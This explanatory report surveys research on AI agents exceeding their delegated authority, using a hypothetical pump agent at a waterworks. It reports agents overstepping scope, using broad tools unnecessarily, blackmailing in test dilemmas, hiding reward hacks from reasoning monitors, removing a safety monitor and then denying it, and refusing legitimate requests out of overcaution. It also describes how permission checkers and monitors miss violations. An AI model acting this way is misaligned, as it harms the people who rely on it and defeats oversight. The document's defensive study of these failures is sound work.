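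Failures had a large effect even on the more careful models. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool at the start in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool after one narrow tool failed in 13 scenarios, and after two failed in another 35. More than 90% of its unnecessary choices therefore came after a failure. Testing an agent only while every tool works would miss most of this behaviour. A waterworks would have the same problem if it tested its pump agent only when every sensor and connection was working.

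Rates were often high in infrastructure tasks, where DeepSeek-v3.2 used a broad tool unnecessarily in 46.4% of scenarios, Grok 4.1 Fast in 42.9% and GPT-5.2 in 14.3%. In this benchmark, infrastructure means cloud services, connected devices and security operations, not pumps or power lines. Yang and colleagues suggest that models treat powerful commands as a normal part of troubleshooting there. Engineers often need administrator rights to repair a server, so a model could easily learn this habit from their written records. The researchers reduced unnecessary use of broad tools with additional training, which the next section discusses.

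*FORTIS* (2026) tests for the same tendency in agents that use "skills", packages that describe how to do a kind of work and which tools to use. An agent can choose a broader skill than it needs, and then a broader tool than the skill's description calls for. Leading models did both at substantial rates in e-mail, online shopping and file management. Giving the pump agent a package labelled "network maintenance" could cause trouble even if the water utility intended the agent to use only the instructions for restarting a pump.

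### Why the rates differ

| Test | Can the agent finish within its limits? | How the test detects a breach | Models | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | Yes | A language model reads the trajectory, with help from automatic checks | 4 | 10.5% to 26.6% |
| ScopeBench | No | The agent hands in the code, or a language model finds a forbidden action | 8 | 13.3% to 65.6% |
| Authorization Drift Benchmark | Usually | A program looks for listed actions | 13 | 2.9% to 60.5% |
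| ToolPrivBench | Yes | The agent uses a broad tool too soon | 11 | Under 10% to 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested on three of these benchmarks. It overstepped in 65.6% of ScopeBench runs and 57.1% of runs on the Authorization Drift Benchmark, but used a broad tool unnecessarily in fewer than 10% of ToolPrivBench scenarios. These differences must come mainly from the tests and the software around the model.

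The rates depend partly on whether an agent can finish the task without exceeding its authority. In ScopeBench, an agent that respects its scope always fails to get the code, while in the other tests it can usually finish the task within its limits. This helps explain why ScopeBench has the highest rate in the table, but not why the Authorization Drift Benchmark's rate is almost as high.

The number of temptations probably accounts for much of that. Most tasks in the Authorization Drift Benchmark contain six planned shortcuts, and taking any one counts as a breach. If an agent took each shortcut with a probability of 13%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.87⁶, or about 57%, which is roughly Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate. The choices are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how an agent that declines most shortcuts can still overstep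 in most runs.

The studies also differ in how clearly the agent can see the boundary. ScopeBench states it in the instructions. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, the agent often has to infer it from professional norms, as a new employee would. Rates were also high in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, where requests left out important details and agents crossed a boundary in more than half of the runs. The pump agent's written policy should make its boundary clearer than that, at least for the equipment the policy mentions.

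The results also depend on who or what judges the runs. Agents handed in the code in 227 (16%) of the 1,440 ScopeBench runs with limits. The language model that read the other trajectories found another 331 apparent breaches, bringing the total to 39%. An expert who checked a sample of those findings agreed with 72% of them. If that proportion held for all 331, the true rate would be about 32%.

Reviewers can also disagree about the boundary. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asks an agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket types. A human reviewer counted this as overstepping, while the language model that judged the runs treated the additions as useful context. Overall, the two agreed on 97 of the 100 trajectories the reviewer checked.

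The results also depend on which models were tested. ToolPrivBench and the Authorization Drift Benchmark include several small or older models that a utility would be unlikely to choose in late 2026. AuthorizationBench used more recent ones, which may partly explain its narrower range. None of the four experiments included the newer GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models that *DEPUTYBENCH* tested. Those models still differed widely in how often they read protected records too early.

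Greater capability doesn't seem to make overstepping unavoidable. Capable models overstepped at high rates in the Authorization Drift Benchmark, but in tests by Caldwell and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 overstepped much less often than the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

### From test rates to a working plant

None of these tests puts an agent in charge of live infrastructure. AuthorizationBench gives an agent five minutes and at most 35 turns, and ToolPrivBench gives it five turns. A pump agent would work for months, so it would have more opportunities to overstep and more time to accumulate outdated instructions. But it would also have a much narrower set of tools than an agent that can use a whole computer, and most of its decisions would be routine. We can't tell from these experiments which of these differences matters more.

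For a rough estimate, a utility would need both quantities from the earlier formula. Suppose the tie switch looks better than the agent's own options on 60 evenings a year. An agent that took 3% of those opportunities would close the switch about twice a year, and one that took 19.2%, the overall rate in AuthorizationBench, would close it eleven or twelve times. Even twice a year is too often, because closing the switch could kill a repair worker. The 3% is invented and the 19.2% doesn't come from a waterworks, so the true number could lie well outside this range.

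The utility has more control over the number of opportunities, which it can reduce by keeping the maintenance password away from the agent. PocketOS could have prevented the loss of its database in the same way. Its founder wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

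## Can a model be trained to stay within its authority?

Removing the maintenance password gives the pump agent fewer opportunities to overstep, and training aims to make it less likely to take those that remain. Training matters most where an agent needs broad access for its ordinary work, because its owner can't withdraw that access.

Developers mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model on examples of good responses or whole trajectories, and it learns to imitate whatever the examples contain, including any written-out reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not the designers intended it.

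### A reward for using no more authority than a task needs

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The tasks involved typing commands on a computer or calling tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A program hidden from the model examined each proposed action, ran it in a sandbox or blocked it, and checked what changed.

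The program rates every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

z = (write, exec, external, secret, scope, persistent)

They stand for changing something, running code, reaching beyond the agent's environment, accessing sensitive data, affecting many things at once, and leaving changes that outlast the task. The program rates each action before it runs and again from its observed effects, then keeps the higher rating for each of the six. So a command that looks harmless but deletes files gets a high rating after it runs, and a blocked command is still rated for what the agent attempted. The trajectory's rating, z_τ, is the highest rating among its actions for each of the six.

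Each task also has an envelope, z_req, which is the authority sufficient to complete it. For a task that asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the envelope allows no writing at all. Copying a record from one online service to another needs both writing and external access, so its envelope is wider. The excess is

Δ = max(z_τ − z_req, 0)

calculated separately for each kind of authority. An agent can't make up for too much external access by writing less than it was allowed to.

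The reward for a trajectory is

R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − (0.20P + 0.75B + 0.05U + 0.05F_u + 0.12F_r)

S is success at the task, E is whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer, and P is the penalty for excess authority. H rewards correctly escalating to a person, and B measures the severity of any actions the program blocked. The remaining terms penalise long or repetitive runs (U), malformed commands (F_u) and reading forbidden files (F_r).

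Suppose the pump agent's task is to keep the feeder within its rating and the reservoir above 50% from 6 to 9 pm. The reservoir starts at 70%. The ratings below are invented, and the smaller penalties are all zero.

| | Envelope | Close the tie switch | Halve the pumps | Halve the pumps and ask the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exec | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| External | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
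| Secret | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scope | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Persistent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total excess | | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All three trajectories complete the task with enough evidence, so each earns 0.80. Closing the switch exceeds the envelope by 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, a total of 2.1. The penalty is 0.20 times that total, which reduces the trajectory's reward to 0.38. Asking earns an extra 0.10 if the designers count it as a correct escalation.

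The table simplifies P to the sum of the excesses. Tu and Tu describe P as combining weighted excess, an added penalty for sensitive data, label confidence and a capped penalty for each excessive step. They don't give the weights or a maximum.

### When overstepping still pays

The missing weights matter on the evening when the reservoir starts at 51% and nobody answers. An agent that runs its pumps at 3 MW, tries every contact and reports that the reservoir has fallen below its floor fails the task. It scores 0.30, with 0.20 for evidence and 0.10 for escalating, while an agent that closes the switch still scores 0.38.

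An unblocked success with full evidence scores 0.80 − 0.20P, which is higher than this honest failure's score whenever P is below 2.5. If P were the average of the six excesses instead of their sum, it could never exceed 1, and such a success would always score higher. The published formula therefore allows a success achieved by overstepping to score higher than an honest failure.

Even a small advantage in reward can steer the training. Tu and Tu train with Dr. GRPO, which has the model attempt each task eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If seven attempts end in honest failure and one closes the switch, the average reward is 0.31. The attempt that closes the switch scores 0.07 above the average and the others score 0.01 below it, so training makes closing the switch more likely.

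The incentive reverses if the program blocks the switch command. With B at 1 and the task unfinished, the reward falls to 0.20 − 0.42 − 0.75, or −0.97. So the reward strongly discourages actions the program blocks as dangerous, but only mildly discourages the excess it allows.

Designers can also change what counts as success. Some of Tu and Tu's tasks require the agent to hand the problem to a person and give properly supported reasons. If the evening at 51% were one of these tasks, the honest agent would score 0.90, while the agent that closed the switch would lose the 0.60 for success and score −0.22.

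Another weakness is that the six ratings measure how powerful an action is but don't record who owns the equipment. If an envelope lets the agent make one agreed change in the distributor's system, operating a different switch there might stay within the same six ratings. Tu and Tu's checks also compare the final state with the required one and reject extra changes. A waterworks would need that check as much as the ratings.

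### What the training achieved

The model attempted each of 1,500 training tasks eight times. Tu and Tu then tested it on 500 other tasks, most of them four times and the more safety-related ones eight times, for 2,896 runs. They call a run a safe success if the agent finishes the task with enough evidence, leaves everything in the required state and doesn't exceed its authority. Safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and excess-authority events fell from 4.56% of runs to 0.79%.

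Most of the rise in safe success came from the agent getting better at finishing tasks. The excess-authority figure counts runs in which the agent finished the task but overstepped its authority, so adding it to the safe-success figure gives the share of all tasks finished. That share rose from about 69% before training to 99% after, which accounts for 30 of the 34 points. The agent also became more restrained, as the share of finished runs that involved overstepping fell from 6.6% to 0.8%.

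These results come from the best of three training runs that differed only in their random seed. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the selected run reached 97.63% safe success and the other two reached 85.98% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu selected the run using these 206 tasks, which are also among the 500, so the headline figure is somewhat inflated. The models from the two weaker runs sometimes sent malformed commands to unfamiliar tools, and someone who repeated the training once could easily get a similar model.

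The selected model did well on new kinds of task within the same simulated environment. All 1,020 of its runs on 200 tasks from new families were safe successes, compared with 689 for the untrained model. It also didn't depend much on reminders in that environment. When Tu and Tu cut its instructions to a single line, safe success hardly changed, although excess-authority events doubled from 0.73% to 1.46%.

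Much of the benefit disappeared outside that environment. On ToolPrivBench, the test described earlier in which narrow tools temporarily fail, the trained model used a broad tool unnecessarily in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained one in 45.2%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools reduced these rates to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. In an unfamiliar setting, the training apparently made the model more restrained only when a prompt also called for restraint.

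Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks. Half imitated the style of ToolPrivBench, with failing tools and convenient shortcuts, and half came from the original set so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. The model's rate on ToolPrivBench fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with the added instruction. This mainly shows that more training can partly repair a known weakness, because Tu and Tu chose the new tasks in response to the model's poor results on this benchmark, though they regard the improvement as evidence of generalisation. A water utility would likewise have to discover that its agent misbehaves when a pump stops responding before it could train the agent not to.

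Tu and Tu recommend using their training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, because a trained preference can't guarantee that an agent will stay within its authority. An agent that overstepped in 0.79% of such tasks and carried out 100 a day would still overstep five or six times a week.

### Training an agent to try again

Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents use broad tools unnecessarily, also tried to train models to avoid this. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 1,994 example trajectories from a larger model, in which the agent compares the tools' permissions and treats a connection error as temporary. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 separate prompts. After training, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons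 at length before acting ended at 18.9%.

The reward ranks four outcomes.

| Outcome | Base reward |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| It tries all three narrow tools, then uses a broad one | 0.3 |
| It fails without using a broad tool | 0.1 |
| It uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones | −1 |

An honest failure always scores higher than using a broad tool too soon, even if the broad tool completes the task, because the adjustments for length and efficiency are too small to reverse that order. Tu and Tu's formula doesn't guarantee this ranking.

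But the second outcome would wrongly teach the pump agent to close the tie switch after trying all its own pumps without success, because that would earn more than giving up. This ranking makes sense in ToolPrivBench because the agent has authority to use all six tools. The distributor's switch would need a separate rule that gives a reward of −1 for closing it, no matter how many alternatives had failed.

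The three models lost little general ability in training, keeping at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and choosing tools. The largest loss was in choosing tools, where Qwen3-4B's score fell from 79.4% to 76.1%. When the version that reasons at length was trained by reinforcement learning without the example trajectories, its reward collapsed towards zero, probably because it seldom produced a successful attempt to learn from. Instructions alone reduced unnecessary use of broad tools less than training did, and they worked less well after a tool had failed.

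The results may overstate what the model learned, because each narrow tool fails on the first attempt and works on the second during both training and testing. A model could do well just by learning to try once more. A broken data link at a pumping station might fail twenty times in a row, and the experiment doesn't show what the trained agent would do then.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary safety training would have been enough. They trained two other models with AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. In Ministral-8B, the harmful behaviour score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but unnecessary use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful behaviour score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is understandable, because an agent has no reason to refuse a request to fill a reservoir,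 and its mistake lies in how it carries the request out.

### Examples of good conduct, or the reasons for it

Tu and Tu's extra tasks and Yang and colleagues' remedy both resemble the test on which they were meant to improve performance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples that resemble the test with training on reasons. Their main tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs.

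The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and explain its choice. They removed those instructions before training the model on the responses, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the difference came from the reasoning that accompanied the behaviour.

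In a third set, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI: they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and they ask for advice. The assistant answers thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution. This set matched the best results from the test-like dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text. Its quality depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

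For the pump agent, the first approach would mean training on thousands of simulated evenings in which an agent leaves a tempting switch alone. In the second, the agent would also explain that a crew might be on the line and that the decision belongs to the distributor. The third might use a conversation in which a plant engineer asks whether to use an old contractor's login to close a neighbour's leaking valve. An agent trained on that conversation might be better prepared for equipment that the simulated evenings didn't include.

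There is some evidence for this kind of transfer. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training against a test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. A utility that both trained and tested its agent on tie-switch evenings would learn little about how the agent would treat a neighbour's valve.

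Training on documents other than example conversations can help too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on documents about different sets of rules. An agent that has only seen examples of others leaving switches alone could learn that switches are dangerous, or that it should respect the owner. Documents that explain the rule could make the second lesson more likely, and that lesson would also apply to other equipment, such as valves.

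None of this directly measures how an agent treats a neighbour's equipment. Blackmail is obvious misconduct, but closing a switch to keep a reservoir full looks like diligent work, and the AgentAlign result shows that a model with one kind of restraint doesn't always have the other. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models from 2025, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

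### When training hides misconduct

An agent trained on a faulty reward can learn to exceed its authority where nobody notices. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still increase the agent's average reward after penalties, training can favour them, and the agent comes to treat safety rules as obstacles.

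Yang and colleagues' numbers can illustrate this. If the permitted route has failed, an honest agent earns 0.1. An agent that closes the switch instead earns −1 if the monitor detects it and 1 if it doesn't, because the run then looks like an ordinary success. If the probability of detection is q, closing the switch earns 1 − 2q on average, which is more than 0.1 whenever q is below 0.45.

Now suppose the monitor notices 90% of closures made through the maintenance account but only 20% of those made through an engineer's personal login. Closing the switch earns −0.8 on average through the maintenance account and 0.6 through the personal login, so training would suppress use of the account and reinforce use of the login. Recorded breaches could fall while the agent closed the switch more often. Baum adds that an agent able to distinguish safety training from ordinary task training could learn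 to follow the rules only during safety training.

Google encountered a related problem by accident. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

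If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to mention fewer of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

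Other developers have made similar mistakes, with less clear effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. OpenAI also found that it had graded some of its models' reasoning, but concluded that it remained useful for monitoring. The outside reviewer mostly agrees in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The amount of pressure may explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's 2025 *CoT Monitoring* experiment, a little pressure on the reasoning improved an agent's behaviour, while too much led it to hide its intentions and continue hacking.

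Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a result is less reassuring if the test can't detect cheating that a model doesn't mention. When training the pump agent, the utility should base any penalty on what the simulated equipment did, such as whether the switch moved, and leave the agent's explanation out of the score.

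### An agent too timid to run its pumps

A test that counted only breaches would give a perfect score to an agent that never acts, even though the feeder would overload at 6 pm. This is partly why Tu and Tu measure safe success. Their reward also discourages inaction, since an agent that does nothing gets about 0, while one that halves its pumps gets 0.80. The formula doesn't count authority below the envelope, so an agent also gains nothing by using less authority than its job requires.

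A heavier penalty for overstepping can undo this balance. Suppose an agent that tries to do its job misjudges its boundary in a share f of runs and succeeds in the rest. With Yang and colleagues' rewards, working earns 1 − 2f on average and giving up earns 0.1, so working is better if f is below 45%. If the utility raised the penalty from 1 to 20 because closing the switch could kill someone, working would earn 1 − 21f, which is better than giving up only if f is below about 4.3%. An agent that misjudged its boundary in 5% of runs would learn to give up and leave the pumps alone.

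The utility would do better to count the harm that idleness causes than to lower the penalty again. If the agent lost 5 points for letting the feeder overload, working would be better as long as f was below about 29%. Training the agent to recognise its boundary more reliably would also help, since it would reduce f without lowering the penalty for breaches.

Overly cautious agents can also ask too many questions. If every escalation earned the 0.10 bonus, the pump agent would learn to consult the distributor before every speed change, and the dispatcher would soon approve its requests without reading them. Tu and Tu reward only correct escalations and penalize unnecessary actions. This works only if the training tasks include some where the agent should proceed without asking.

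One way to provide them is to train on pairs of evenings that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the distributor has agreed to 4 MW on one evening, and the usual 3 MW limit applies on the other. In another pair, the agent may pump above its normal limit on one evening because there is a large fire, and there is no fire on the other. An agent that always chose the lower figure would fail half of these tasks. The utility should then test both how often the agent oversteps and how often it refuses legitimate requests, because the GPT-6.2 models in *DEPUTYBENCH* rarely overstepped but still refused many legitimate requests.

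The envelopes can be wrong too, as Tu and Tu acknowledge. If an engineer forgot about fires when setting the pump agent's envelope, training would punish the agent for pumping hard during a fire. The utility could correct the same mistake in a written permission policy in minutes, but it would have to retrain the agent to undo what it learned. The utility should therefore train the agent on lasting principles, such as leaving a neighbour's equipment to its owner, and put limits that may change, such as 3 MW, in the policy and the agent's instructions.

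## How can others check that an agent stayed within its authority?

Permissions and training can't guarantee that the pump agent will stay within its authority, so the water utility and the electricity distributor need a way to check whether it did. A second program can assess each action before it happens, and a reviewer can go through the records later. The utility and the distributor can't rely on the agent's own account, since an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor later denied doing so.

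### The record of one evening

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as information that would help explain an incident. It also recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. To judge whether an agent had authority for what it did, an auditor also needs to know who delegated the task and what the scope was at the time.

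For an evening when the reservoir starts at 70%, the record could begin like this:

```
Period:        12 August, 17:30 to 21:00
Delegated by:  water utility, shift operator (name and login)
Acting:        pump agent, own account, model version
Scope:         policy 12, approved 3 August
               pumps 1 to 5 only; no switches
               total of 3 MW from 18:00 to 21:00,
               4 MW at other times
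Escalation:    17:30, to the distributor's control room
               17:41, answer: "No, crew on the other line"
```

The rest of the record lists each action.

| Time | Attempted action | Decision | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | Ask the control room to close the tie switch | Allowed | Answer arrives at 17:41 |
| 17:59 | Set pumps 1 to 5 to 0.4 MW each | Allowed | Four pumps at 0.4 MW, pump 3 still at 0.8 MW |
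| 18:02 | Set pump 3 to 0.4 MW again | Allowed | Pump 3 at 0.4 MW, feeder at 19 MW |
| 18:40 | Close the tie switch | Blocked | Switch still open |
| 20:00 | Set pumps 1 to 5 to 0.6 MW each | Allowed | Pumps at 3 MW in total, feeder at 20 MW |

At 18:40 the agent tried to make a line live, an hour after learning that a crew was working on it. An auditor who looked only at the effects would miss this, because the feeder stayed within its rating, the reservoir ended the peak at 62.5%, and the switch never moved. Only the policy stopped the agent, and the utility should know that before it loosens the policy or gives the agent more access.

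A log of attempts alone would also mislead. At 17:59 it would show commands to slow five pumps, but not that one pump hadn't responded. And if the feeder's load fell by 3 MW with no command in the log, somebody must have closed the switch. It might have been the control room, or the agent might have reached the switch by a route the log doesn't cover. The auditor can spot these mismatches only by comparing attempts with effects.

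The two kinds of entry should therefore come from different sources. The software that passes on the agent's commands can log every attempt, including those it blocks, while meters record the effects. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either record. The switch's position has to come from the distributor, and the two companies' clocks have to agree, because a difference of a few minutes could make the switch appear to move before the command.

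The record should also contain the scope as it stood that evening, not a link to the current policy. If the distributor agreed a week later to a higher limit of 4 MW, an auditor who applied the new limit to that evening could overlook a breach.

### Checking each action before it happens

A permission checker fills in the "decision" column. For the pump policy, the checker is a program with fixed rules, but a coding agent's commands vary too much for that, so some developers use a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces most of the approval prompts in the company's coding agent. Actions that only read data and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without its review. It checks nearly everything else, including system commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons at more length about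 anything it has flagged.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations because they might persuade the checker to approve, and hides tool output because it might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which Claude had been overeager, meaning that it tried to help but went further than the user wanted. The checker let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. For a pump agent that issues 240 commands a day, the first stage alone would mistakenly block about twenty commands a day, and the two stages together would block about one.

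In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. If the shift operator had written "sort out the feeder tonight", a similar checker might have taken that as permission to close the switch.

An outside test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced a much worse figure. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the risks were not. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 81.0% of the out-of-scope ones went ahead. The permission checker never saw 36.8% of the 253 actions because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 it judged, it allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

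Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in workloads and don't consider the two results contradictory. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so each had already looked wrong to someone. In the outside test, many out-of-scope actions look routine unless the checker knows whose files are involved.

Checking only commands can miss edits that have the same effect. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files where the system stored its state. In those clean-up tasks, 92.9% of out-of-scope actions went through. A waterworks would have the same gap if it checked every command to the pumps but let the agent edit the pumps' timetable unchecked.

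Anthropic has since published a larger test, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already seen 50 or more prompts. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that a checker can spot obvious danger better than a tired person can, but weaker evidence about the tie switch, because the command to close it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who owns the switch or where the crew is.

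Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which will help only if they receive few such requests.

### Telling the checker what the scope is

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated why checkers miss so many out-of-scope actions. The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks, and the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them.

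In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. A person reading the same text couldn't have known those rules either, so the high miss rates are partly due to missing information.

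The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change. For example, it could change only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to one named component. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again, without carrying them out.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
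|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20% to 26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a checker can't achieve just by becoming stricter. Using a stronger model without stating the scope didn't have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

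Checkers also gave inconsistent answers. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, with the original requests each time, and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An auditor who reruns a checker to learn why it approved an action may therefore get a different decision, so the record has to include the original decision.

Finally, the agents did all 128 tasks again with the scope stated. None of the tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, compared with 13 of Claude Code's, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's the first time. The agents hadn't proposed any out-of-scope actions, so this improvement came from them and not from their checkers. The agents also did the work better. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94%.

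This is encouraging for the pump agent, whose scope is short and easy to state. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues wrote their statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements, which a utility is likely to write when it forgets a valve or relies on an old asset register. They also tested only one set of deliberately ambiguous software tasks, and each agent repeated each task only once. No attacker tried to get an out-of-scope action past the checkers.

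Written limits had much less effect in ScopeBench, probably because its agents, unlike the agents in these tasks, can't reach their goal within scope. A clear scope should therefore help the pump agent most when the reservoir is at 70%. It may help much less at 51%, when staying within scope could mean letting the reservoir fall below its floor.

A checker also has to identify what a command would affect. Some of the tasks involved cancelling a computing job by its number, which doesn't show whose job it is. Across ten model settings that the researchers compared separately, checkers that knew the rules but couldn't see the output of earlier commands missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see it. If the pump agent sent a command to close "switch 17", its checker would need the asset register to find out that the switch belongs to the distributor. Showing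 the checker tool output conflicts with Anthropic's reason for hiding it, so a waterworks should supply the register from a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can alter.

A checker may approve an action even when it recognises that the agent lacks authority. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one round with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible. Closing the tie switch is also easy to reverse, so the utility should require authority as a separate condition that a low risk rating can't override.

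### Reading the record afterwards

A reviewer who reads the record later can't stop an action but has more evidence, including the action's effects and everything the agent did next. People can't read every record, so researchers increasingly have a language model read them first.

Caldwell and colleagues did this for ScopeBench. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the agent's task, its limits and a list of forbidden actions that the agent hadn't seen. It could search the trajectory and open any step. To report a breach, it had to cite a specific command, name the limit the command crossed and explain its reasoning. The researchers didn't tell it which model it was judging or whether the agent had submitted the secret code.

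The judge counted a forbidden attempt as a breach even if it failed, which is the right rule for the pump agent's blocked command at 18:40. In 285 of the 331 apparent breaches that the judge added, the agent never obtained the code, so a program that searched trajectories for the code would have missed them.

The researchers first compared the judge with people to find out how far they could trust it. Five annotators marked the out-of-scope commands in each of 100 trajectories, and the majority decided whether a trajectory contained a breach. The judge flagged all 74 trajectories with a breach. It also flagged nine of the 26 without one, though in eight of those nine, one or two annotators had also flagged the trajectory. The annotators were unanimous on only 68 of the 100.

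The researchers had access to these trajectories while developing the judge, so this result could overstate its accuracy. The expert who agreed with 72% of a sample of the judge's findings provided better evidence. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, the expert also labelled 50 runs that the judge had cleared, and found no missed breaches.

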